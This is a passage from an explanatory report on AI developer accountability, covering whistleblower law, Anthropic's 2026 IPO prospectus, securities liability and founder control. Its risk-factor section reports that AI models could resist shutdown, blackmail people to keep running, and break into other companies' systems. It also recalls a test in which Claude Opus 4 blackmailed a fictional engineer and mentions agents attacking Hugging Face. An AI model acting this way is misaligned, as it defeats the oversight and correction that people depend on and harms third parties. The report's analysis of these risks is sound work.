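| The SEC | Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17; SB 53 if her job covers serious safety risks | Investors knew the result, so there may be no securities violation | Yes |
| California's attorney general | SB 53, or the state's general whistleblower law | Depends on her job and on whether the company broke a law | Probably |
| Her manager | The same two state laws | Dodd-Frank does not apply | Yes |
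| A newspaper | None of these laws | The company could dismiss and sue her | No |

An employee who goes to the SEC does not have to prove fraud, but she must reasonably believe that she is reporting a possible securities violation. That belief is hard to justify if the investors already had the safety information she is reporting. She would have a better argument if she knew of someone who bought shares from a former employee without seeing that information. If she is worried only about harm to the public, Dodd-Frank probably won't help her.

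The state attorney general is a more natural choice for the employee's report, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the employee tests models for dangerous capabilities, she can report both the danger and the false announcement. If she works on the billing system and came across the file, SB 53 does not cover her, but she could still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law.

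If the company had made no statement about the test and no law had required one, the billing engineer would have no violation to report. She would lose her protection under section 1102.5, even though the danger to the public would be the same. The tester could still report that danger under SB 53.

Both state laws would also cover a report to her manager. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and generally inform directors of reports every quarter. A tester could therefore use the channel to reach the board if management left the failed test out of its slides, but the channel only reaches people within the company.

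None of these laws protects an employee who gives the file to a newspaper, even if all of it is accurate. Yet documents that former employees gave to Vox helped change OpenAI's exit terms.

Even an employee with legal protection may lose her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both California laws help employees somewhat in such disputes. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

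### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep much of their work confidential. A competitor could save years of research by learning how a company trained its model. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Safety tests can also be sensitive, because a full report on how a model helped testers with a biological weapon might help someone build one.

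In September 2026 two senators introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

But these reasons for keeping particular information secret do not justify a lifelong ban on criticism, which would apply even to a former employee who revealed nothing secret. They are also a weak argument against confidential reports to a government agency. A 2016 federal law already protects people from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection, too, may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

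Secrecy can also hide poor security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said the company had reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak protection against theft and later cited the memo as a reason for dismissing him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Grassley's bill would protect reports of this kind, so stronger whistleblower rights could help keep models secure.

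Companies have a better case against employees who publish confidential information themselves. An engineer may misunderstand a test or not know that colleagues have already fixed the problem, and nobody can make the information secret again. The letter's signatories would answer that employees need this freedom only until they have a trustworthy alternative. Whoever received their warnings would need the technical expertise to judge them and independence from management.

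The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee comes close to this. But its chair, Kolter, is not an employee of the company and does not clearly have authority over its engineers, so SB 53 may not protect someone who reports a failed test directly to him.

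## What SpaceX and Anthropic said about AI risk when they went public

While Anthropic was private, its leaders could describe the dangers of AI in essays, interviews and posts without a regulator reading them first. To go public in 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, each had to disclose its risks in a prospectus. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Few companies have said anything like that when selling shares. But lawyers help write these warnings, partly to protect the company, and Anthropic's staff had used much stronger words a few weeks earlier.

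### From a confidential draft to the first day of trading

A company preparing to list writes its registration statement with its lawyers, accountants and the banks that will sell the shares, then submits a confidential draft to the SEC. SEC staff reply with a comment letter, often about a month later. They may ask the company to explain its accounting, support a promotional claim or describe a risk more specifically. The company answers each comment and submits an amended draft, repeating this until the staff have no more questions. The staff check whether the document meets the disclosure rules, not whether the shares are a good investment or the company's product is safe.

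The company must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of meetings where executives present the company to investors. It then files further amendments with newer figures and a price range. Once the SEC declares the statement effective, the sale can go ahead.

Anthropic went through all this in less than six months. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* gives the filing dates.

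| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits its first confidential draft |
| June to October | It submits five confidential amendments |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| Late September | Reuters and other outlets see a draft that is circulating among investors |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes the S-1 |
| 2 November | It adds third-quarter results and its contractual commitments |
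| 19 November | The shares begin trading |

### What a company may say before the sale

The Securities Act of 1933 also limits what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares, a time lawyers call the quiet period. The company may not offer shares to the public until it publicly files a registration statement, and a confidential draft does not count. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly. An interview that praises the company's prospects can be an offer even if nobody mentions shares, because it may excite investors before they have a prospectus to check it against. After the public filing, the company may make offers, but written ones generally have to be the prospectus or meet strict conditions.

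Rule 135 exempts bare announcements. Anthropic relied on it on 1 June to say that it had submitted a draft, had not set a price or number of shares, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. Another exemption lets a company privately gauge interest among large institutions. The September draft may have reached investors this way, and the press through them.

Remarks to the press have got companies into trouble under these limits. Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* before the company's 2004 listing, and Google had to add the full text to its prospectus and warn that buyers might be able to demand their money back. In 2011 the chairman of Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, told a reporter that the company would be "wildly profitable", and Groupon had to tell investors to disregard the remark.

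Amodei's essay was mainly about danger. He published it on Anthropic's website while the SEC was still reviewing the draft. In it, he called on developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, according to Savage Minds' *Anthropic’s IPO*.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes Amodei's reasons: AI was beginning to help build the next generation of AI, including at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He disclosed that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, and wrote that the company still understood only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models.

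He first proposed that outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access similar to that of its own risk staff, and publish findings that the company could not censor for being unfavorable. He then proposed that developers in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, which would require an exemption from antitrust law, and that their governments negotiate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

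The essay was probably lawful. Under Rule 163A, a communication made more than 30 days before the public filing is not an offer if it does not mention the planned sale and the company takes reasonable steps to stop it from spreading during those 30 days. Amodei published the essay 44 days before the filing, but the condition about spreading is harder to satisfy for an essay that was on the company's own website and that the whole industry was discussing. Even if the rule did not protect the essay, the SEC would have had to argue that a call for the industry to slow down was an attempt to interest people in Anthropic's shares.

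Some people saw Amodei's essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, though Alberto himself takes Amodei's worries at face value. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, in the days before the essay, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that the wider debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public.

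A warning can help sell shares by making the product sound powerful and the company sound careful. But this one also gave the banks a reason to lower the price or postpone the sale, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* noted two days later. Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Slower growth and falling prices for AI services could explain much of that drop, so it is a poor measure of the essay's effect. There is no public sign that the SEC objected to the essay.

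The essay also affected what the prospectus had to contain. A chief executive takes a risk if he publicly calls for a slowdown while his company's prospectus describes rapid growth without mentioning it. John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that companies often amend their filings before an IPO and can do so quickly. He thought Anthropic might already have disclosed enough. At least one passage was probably new, because Anthropic committed in the public S-1 to the embedded evaluators that Amodei had announced in September.

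The rules conflicted as the sale approached. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineering blog Tech Trenches. Rule 163A could not cover his X post, which came after the filing or within the 30 days before it, though the post may have been lawful for other reasons.

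When a columnist asked Anthropic about the S-1, including its warnings about humanity, the company declined to comment and cited the quiet period (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026)). Companies often read quiet-period rules more cautiously than they need to. As a result, Anthropic would not explain its warnings in the weeks when most people were reading them.

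### The dangers in Anthropic's filing

SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages. Anthropic's risk discussion took up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus. Much of it covered ordinary business risks such as competition, the supply of chips and the loss of key staff, but some covered what the company's own models might do.

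Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people misuse, copy or weaponize them, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In another passage, it attributed the warning to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting. The company said it tried to reduce these risks but gave "no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

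Anthropic warned in its filing that models could "resist shutdown", use "blackmail" to persuade people to keep them running, and break into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to. The company had already reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test scenario when it learned that he was about to replace it. It also cited the year's cybersecurity incidents in the filing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

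Anthropic also conceded that testing before release has limits. It wrote that some capabilities might appear only after customers were using a model, which could lead to safety incidents or force the company to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense" (The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). This may be one of the most useful admissions in the document for anyone relying on a developer's statement that a model passed its tests, because that statement can be honest even if the tests missed a danger.

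Anthropic's filing warned that when AI helps to build AI, models could pass their flaws on to the next generation in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company also presented this self-improvement as its core business plan and claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, investors were funding a process that Anthropic said it might become unable to check.

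Investors got some outside evidence on this point before the shares began trading. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches' summary, the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgment of it.

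Anthropic's passage on insurance gives one of the better indications of how large the company thought the damage could be. It said a catastrophic incident might cause losses too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. The company would then have to pay the rest itself. Shareholders have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested, and once the company ran out of money, the victims would bear the remaining loss.

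Anthropic also listed its safety precautions among the risks, writing that they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". It said it had recently delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. It also warned that its leaders' public statements, including its chief executive's on safety, had drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. According to Newsbeast, the company feared investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa problems for its staff.

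Readers learned much less about Anthropic's spending on safety. Press accounts reported that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity for its models in 2025, but gave no figure for safety research or testing. Accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not how much of that went on safety. Without that figure, investors could not tell whether safety work took 1 per cent of Anthropic's budget or 20 per cent.

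### SpaceX's shorter list

SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus, according to Boston 25 News, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's took up about 28 per cent. These page counts do not show that Anthropic was roughly twice as frank.

SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access as well as building AI models, so its 38 pages had to cover risks from rocket explosions to AI. Anthropic had more room for AI because it sells little else. The length of a risk section also depends on the lawyers, since one firm may describe a danger in a single careful paragraph while another repeats it under five headings. Mowshowitz complains that much of Anthropic's filing is repetition. The counts do not show how SpaceX described the dangers of xAI's models, or how prominently.

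SpaceX also only had to disclose what was material to its own shareholders, and a failed safety test at xAI might not be. But those shareholders have a large stake in AI safety, partly through Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' account of the S-1, Anthropic agreed between May and October 2026 to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. If a serious accident made Anthropic stop training or releasing models, one of SpaceX's largest customers could be in difficulty. An investor assessing that risk would learn more from Anthropic's prospectus than from a longer one from SpaceX.

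### What Anthropic's own people had said

In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that leading AI developers were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. The website The State of AI quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the decade and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

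Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and ran the research most relevant to the question, so his remarks are harder to dismiss than an outsider's. But his figure was a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. The State of AI observed that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with few consequences for five years, and would now have to state its view in a document that its officers and directors signed.

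| Subject | What Anthropic's people said in September | What the company told investors in October |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Hubinger: above 10 per cent within the decade | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Control of much more capable AI | Hubinger: no plan yet for superintelligence | No assurance that its efforts to reduce the risks will succeed |
| Knowledge of its own models | Amodei: it understands a tiny fraction of what happens inside them | Some capabilities may appear only after release |
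| AI that builds AI | Amodei: this is starting to happen, including at Anthropic | Progress could outrun its ability to evaluate new models |
| A slowdown | Amodei: the industry must slow down | Safety measures could let competitors get ahead |

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment failures as everyday technical problems. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound like a company with a great mission, but also as normal as possible.

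Most newspapers thought the filing was unusually frank. The Los Angeles Times called it "an extraordinary document", and Hindustan Times called it one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that "this is not an ordinary technology risk". Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, was less surprised and told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

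The press compared the filing with other prospectuses, and by that standard it is startling that a company lists human extinction among the hazards of its product, whereas Mowshowitz compared it with Hubinger's posts, which make it seem mild. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging whether Anthropic told investors what its own people believed, and he is largely right on the points in the table. "We do not yet have a plan" is much more alarming than "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", which a drug company could write about a clinical trial.

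The grammar he complains about also changes the meaning. The Los Angeles Times quotes a passage in which AI poses these risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". An investor could reasonably take this to mean that the danger comes from careless developers and that Anthropic is not one of them. Hubinger argued that even careful developers do not yet know how to develop and deploy AI responsibly.

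But Anthropic's leaders may not all agree with Hubinger, despite his "we". Amodei, the chief executive, seems to hold a view close to the one in the filing. In a second essay, published on 30 November, after the listing, he argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. "With the right choices, we can make them very small," he wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position to justify building the technology. That may be so, but the position is consistent with much of what Amodei said before the listing, including his estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly. The filing's conditional wording may therefore reflect his real opinion as well as his lawyers' caution.

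### Whether SEC staff softened the warnings

Anthropic might also have written a blunter draft and softened it for the SEC. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the seven versions of the S-1 up to 26 October and concludes that "the Staff made them say less".

The lawyer's examples all concern business. Anthropic dropped a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". It replaced a projection-based figure for revenue per employee with one based on past results, and it added warnings about its projected annual revenue. The lawyer inferred the SEC's comments from these edits without having seen them, and said they resembled comments he had seen on other companies' metrics for a decade. He may well be right about those passages, but the National Law Review cautions that companies also change their drafts because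 their business has changed or their managers chose differently.

The claim does not seem to apply to warnings about danger. Savage Minds reports that the draft Reuters saw in September already contained "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", "resist shutdown" and a reference to blackmail, and all of these were in the public version a month later. The risk factors took up 80 of that draft's 261 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By late October they had grown by 13 pages, though the rest of the document had grown faster.

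This comparison starts with a late draft. Anthropic submitted its first version in June, and SEC staff had probably commented on it before Reuters saw anything. The SEC has now put every version online, so anyone can compare the safety passages in the June and final drafts, but the lawyer's newsletter and the National Law Review both focused on control and finance.

SEC staff would have had little reason to ask for a weaker warning. They usually want companies to make their risk factors more specific, and they often object when a company surrounds a risk with reassurance about how well it manages it. An edit that weakened the warning is more likely to have come from Anthropic's own lawyers or bankers, who had shares to sell. The SEC's comment letters should partly settle where the edit came from. The SEC releases them no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect,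 which for a listing on 19 November means mid-December at the earliest.

Anthropic's first draft left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and contained no special share for the founders. The company added one, carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote, in a later amendment. That change may have more bearing on safety than any edit to the risk factors.

### Why risk factors are weak evidence of belief

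A company has good reason to list a danger whether or not its leaders worry about it, because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to claim later that the company hid the risk. Coffee told Hindustan Times that Anthropic's disclosures would limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. The protection comes from the disclosure itself, since the SEC does not vouch for what a prospectus contains. Lawyers include almost every risk because leaving out one that later materializes can be very expensive, while including one that never does only adds a paragraph and perhaps causes some embarrassment.

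The passages the press quoted also contain no probabilities. "Could" is accurate whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, so Hubinger and a colleague who thought his estimate absurd could both have agreed with the same sentence. The rules do not require a company to estimate how likely its risks are, and few would volunteer a number that investors could later use against them. Without a probability, the warning is almost impossible to falsify and nearly useless to a government deciding how much precaution the danger justifies.

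Extinction is an especially odd risk to disclose to investors because it hardly affects which shares they should buy. A shareholder who dies in a catastrophe is no worse off for having owned Anthropic than for having owned a soft drinks company. Investors can price the risk of a lawsuit or a delayed model, but they have no way to price an event that would end the market. The investor Brad Gerstner, whose firm had helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round, wrote that "the market knows how to price risk", but this does not apply to extinction.

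Investors therefore pay most attention to smaller accidents, and the risk factors reflect this. Trevor Noren, an analyst at Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" would mean for Anthropic's ability to grow. The company warned that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business". The prospectus treats this regulation as part of the harm, though for most people it might be the best thing to come out of such an incident.

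A company whose leaders privately thought the danger was negligible might have filed much the same warnings as Anthropic, so the warnings are weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. This does not show that Anthropic's warnings were insincere. Amodei was publicly worried about AI long before he had any shares to sell to the public.

The statements of fact in the filing are better evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false claim about this would have carried legal risk. It had also chosen to delay, which a leader who thought the danger was negligible would have had less reason to do. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January.

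Tech Trenches, which is generally scornful of Anthropic, accepts for this reason that "something was moved". But it points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. It adds that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk in October and, once the shares were trading, to everyone else as leadership on safety.

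## What a stock market listing adds to leaders' accountability

Suppose Anthropic had invented its claim that it delayed pretraining by more than a month. Someone who heard such a claim and then bought shares while the company was private would have had to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless. A buyer in the November 2026 offering would not have to prove this, because Anthropic put the claim in its registration statement.

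A listing makes leaders more answerable for what they say, but it doesn't necessarily let outsiders replace them. Although shareholders in listed companies elect directors, the founders of Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have all kept most of the general votes.

### Liability for the registration statement

If a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, anyone who bought the shares without knowing the truth can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They do not have to prove intent or carelessness, and in the first year they generally do not have to show that they relied on the document.

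If the registration statement is misleading, investors can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, every director, the banks that sold the shares, and experts such as accountants for the parts they certified. The signatories must include the chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the board. Anthropic's trustees are not on this list, although an investor might try to argue that they control the company and share its liability.

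The company has almost no defense if the statement was false. The individuals and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was true. So if engineers had given Amodei a false date for the delay, Anthropic would still be liable, but he could defend himself by showing how he had checked it. Section 11 therefore gives a chief executive a reason to ask about a test result, whereas under Rule 10b-5 one who never asked may be safer than one who did.

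Leaders seldom pay these claims themselves, because the company and its insurers usually do. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid from their own pockets. In one of them, the outside directors of the telecoms company WorldCom paid almost $25 million.

Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, so buyers could in theory recover up to $93.5 billion. Someone who paid $83 and sold at $50 after the truth came out could claim up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that the defendants could attribute to other causes. Someone who paid $111.50, the first price on the exchange, and also sold at $50 could still claim no more than $33 a share, because the law measures the loss from the offering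 price.

Buyers on the exchange face another difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that they must show their own shares came from the registered offering. That becomes hard once other shares are in circulation, since brokers hold them all in a common pool. At Anthropic, other shares were circulating early. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that on 27 November Krishna Rao, the finance chief, sold 830,000 shares he had just acquired by exercising an option. Someone who bought Anthropic shares the following week may be unable to prove that theirs were not among the shares he sold.

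### Reports, certifications and equal disclosure

Section 11 covers only the contents of the registration statement when it took effect. After that, Anthropic has to file annual, quarterly and event reports, with the first annual report due by the end of March 2027. A false safety claim in those reports can be fraud under Rule 10b-5, though that is difficult to prove. But the company has to make dated statements regularly instead of choosing when to speak.

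The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood. Willfully signing a false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. They must also certify that the company has procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to disclose.

The certification about procedures may matter more for safety. If managers leave a failed test out of their reports to executives, the executives can truthfully say they didn't know about it. But the SEC can still ask whether the company had a working system for passing on such results. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million, without admitting or denying the findings, partly because it had no adequate way to collect complaints about workplace misconduct and assess whether investors needed to know. The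 SEC did not have to show that Activision had lied about the complaints. A failed safety test would raise the same issue only if it could be material to investors.

Since December 2023, public companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a model's weights could easily qualify. An Anthropic model's break-in to another company's computers would probably fall outside this requirement, because it concerns danger to the reporting company's own systems and data.

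Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, restricts selective disclosure. If a senior official of a reporting company gives material information to an analyst, or to a shareholder who might trade on it, the company must also give it to the public, simultaneously if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if it was accidental. OpenAI can send a failed test result to its ten largest investors and nobody else. Anthropic can tell an investor privately only if the investor agrees to keep the result confidential, and an investor who then traded on it would risk an insider trading case.

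The rule requires a company to treat investors equally when it discloses information, but it does not require disclosure. If Anthropic tells no investor about a failed test, it complies with the rule because it has treated them all alike. It can also tell a government agency without telling the public, because the rule does not cover disclosure to an agency that is not trading shares.

Reed Hastings, an Anthropic director, was chief executive of Netflix in 2012 when he wrote on his Facebook page that customers had watched a billion hours in a month. The SEC investigated under Regulation FD because Netflix had not announced the figure elsewhere. It brought no case, and said companies could use social media if they first told investors where to look. This guidance matters to Anthropic because Amodei often makes important announcements in essays and on X.

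Executives' share trades also become public after a listing, usually within two business days. Rao bought his shares for about $1.30 each and sold them for between $90 and $92, receiving roughly $75 million. The filing does not include his reason for selling, and people with most of their wealth in one company often sell some of their shares. But if several executives sold shortly before a safety incident became known, outsiders could see the sales and ask about them. At OpenAI, outsiders would normally have to learn of such sales from the press.

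### Amodei's listing-day promise

According to Hindustan Times, Amodei prefaced his listing-day promise to pace Anthropic's systems with "to state it unequivocally", and said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe.

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic's testers ask in August 2027 for two more months to test a new model, but managers release it anyway. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network, Anthropic's shares fall by 30 per cent, and investors sue over the promise.

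Section 11 would probably not help investors sue over Amodei's message, because the SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), a day before the message came out. Investors who bought in the offering at $83 had also agreed to the price before they could read the message. That leaves investors who bought on the exchange afterwards, and they would have to use Rule 10b-5.

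They would first have to show that the promise was false when Amodei made it. Ignoring the testers in August would not prove that he was insincere in November. A board paper from October 2026 that fixed the release date regardless of the test results would be much better evidence. Anthropic could also reply that it did have confidence in the model, and that Amodei never said the testers had to share that confidence.

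Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that most of Amodei's plan for pacing depended on the whole industry. If that reading is right, the promise went further than the prospectus investors had just received. The investors' lawyer would call the promise misleading, and Anthropic's lawyer would respond that the prospectus had warned them.

Anthropic might also invoke the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects some forecasts, including plans for future operations. The Act protects a reporting company if it gave meaningful warnings with the forecast, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But it excludes statements made "in connection with an initial public offering", when investors have no public record by which to judge the company's predictions.

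Amodei spoke one day after the registration took effect and one day before the offering closed, so a court could well apply the exclusion. Anthropic would answer that it had already sold the shares. With or without the exclusion, investors would have to prove that Amodei did not mean the promise, so the dispute would probably not decide the case. The exclusion matters more for ordinary predictions, such as when a model will be ready or how much it will earn.

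Investors would then have to connect the promise to the share price. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it had affected the price. Goldman had said that its clients' interests always came first, and an appeals court later ended the class action. Amodei's promise is more specific than Goldman's, but the shares were already rising by a third on their first day, so the effect of one message would be hard to isolate.

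The investors' loss might also have a different cause. The shares could have fallen because hospitals were suing Anthropic, whether or not Amodei had meant what he said. On these facts the investors would probably lose their case.

A later statement could give investors a much stronger case. Suppose Anthropic set the August release date in June, and in July an executive assured analysts on a results call that the company would wait as long as necessary. Investors could compare the transcript of the call with the internal schedule. A listed company answers analysts' questions every quarter, so its leaders have many chances to repeat a promise that is no longer true.

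### Who can replace Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic has five classes of shares, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
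| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus, as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders do not reach a majority, that vote generally follows the split among Class A shares, so the public would have real influence only then.

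The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven together, roughly a tenth of the company, including some options and shares they had not yet received. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1 per cent of the vote.

Anthropic created the Class F share for the listing, so going public strengthened the founders' position. Class F ends some time after too few founders remain, but accounts of the terms differ. Lichtenberg puts the threshold at fewer than three founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Antropico*, on the final prospectus, puts it at three and adds a further 450 days before the company takes the share back. Even then, shareholders could not replace the board in a single election. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according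 to KSL, and the Trust would still choose most of them.

NDTV Profit points out that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. But it can replace the directors it elects, who hold four of the seven seats and could dismiss him if they all agreed. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with four votes too. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

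In October the Trust had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. He has a point about the trustees' expertise, but they do not need to run tests themselves if they choose directors who insist on seeing the results.

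Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the independent Trust elects most of its directors. Controlled companies can skip some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations, which gives a founder more influence. The effect is limited because the audit and compensation committees have only independent directors, and the board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

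### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees keep their power over the board only as long as those two groups accept it.

Founders and employees may be able to jointly change the Trust's rights, much as a large majority of shareholders could before the listing, but the evidence is incomplete. The S-1's cover confirms that employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", but does not name them. Popular AI calls these matters specified protections. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment.

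They do not suggest that the founders and staff can cancel an ordinary decision, such as the choice of a director. The S-1 excludes Class T directors from the elections in which the founders' share votes. "Overrule" is therefore probably too broad a word to describe a power to rewrite the rules, though that power could matter just as much over time. If the trustees' directors dismissed Amodei, his supporters might not be able to reverse the vote, but they could threaten to take away the Trust's power to repeat it.

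OpenAI's employees exerted similar influence without special shares when they threatened to resign. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of that influence. Whether this makes AI safer depends on whether the staff worry more about catastrophe or about the value of their shares.

### Founder control elsewhere, and shareholder proposals

| Company | Who controls the general vote | Who elects most directors |
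|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% | The Trust |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, roughly 85% | Musk |
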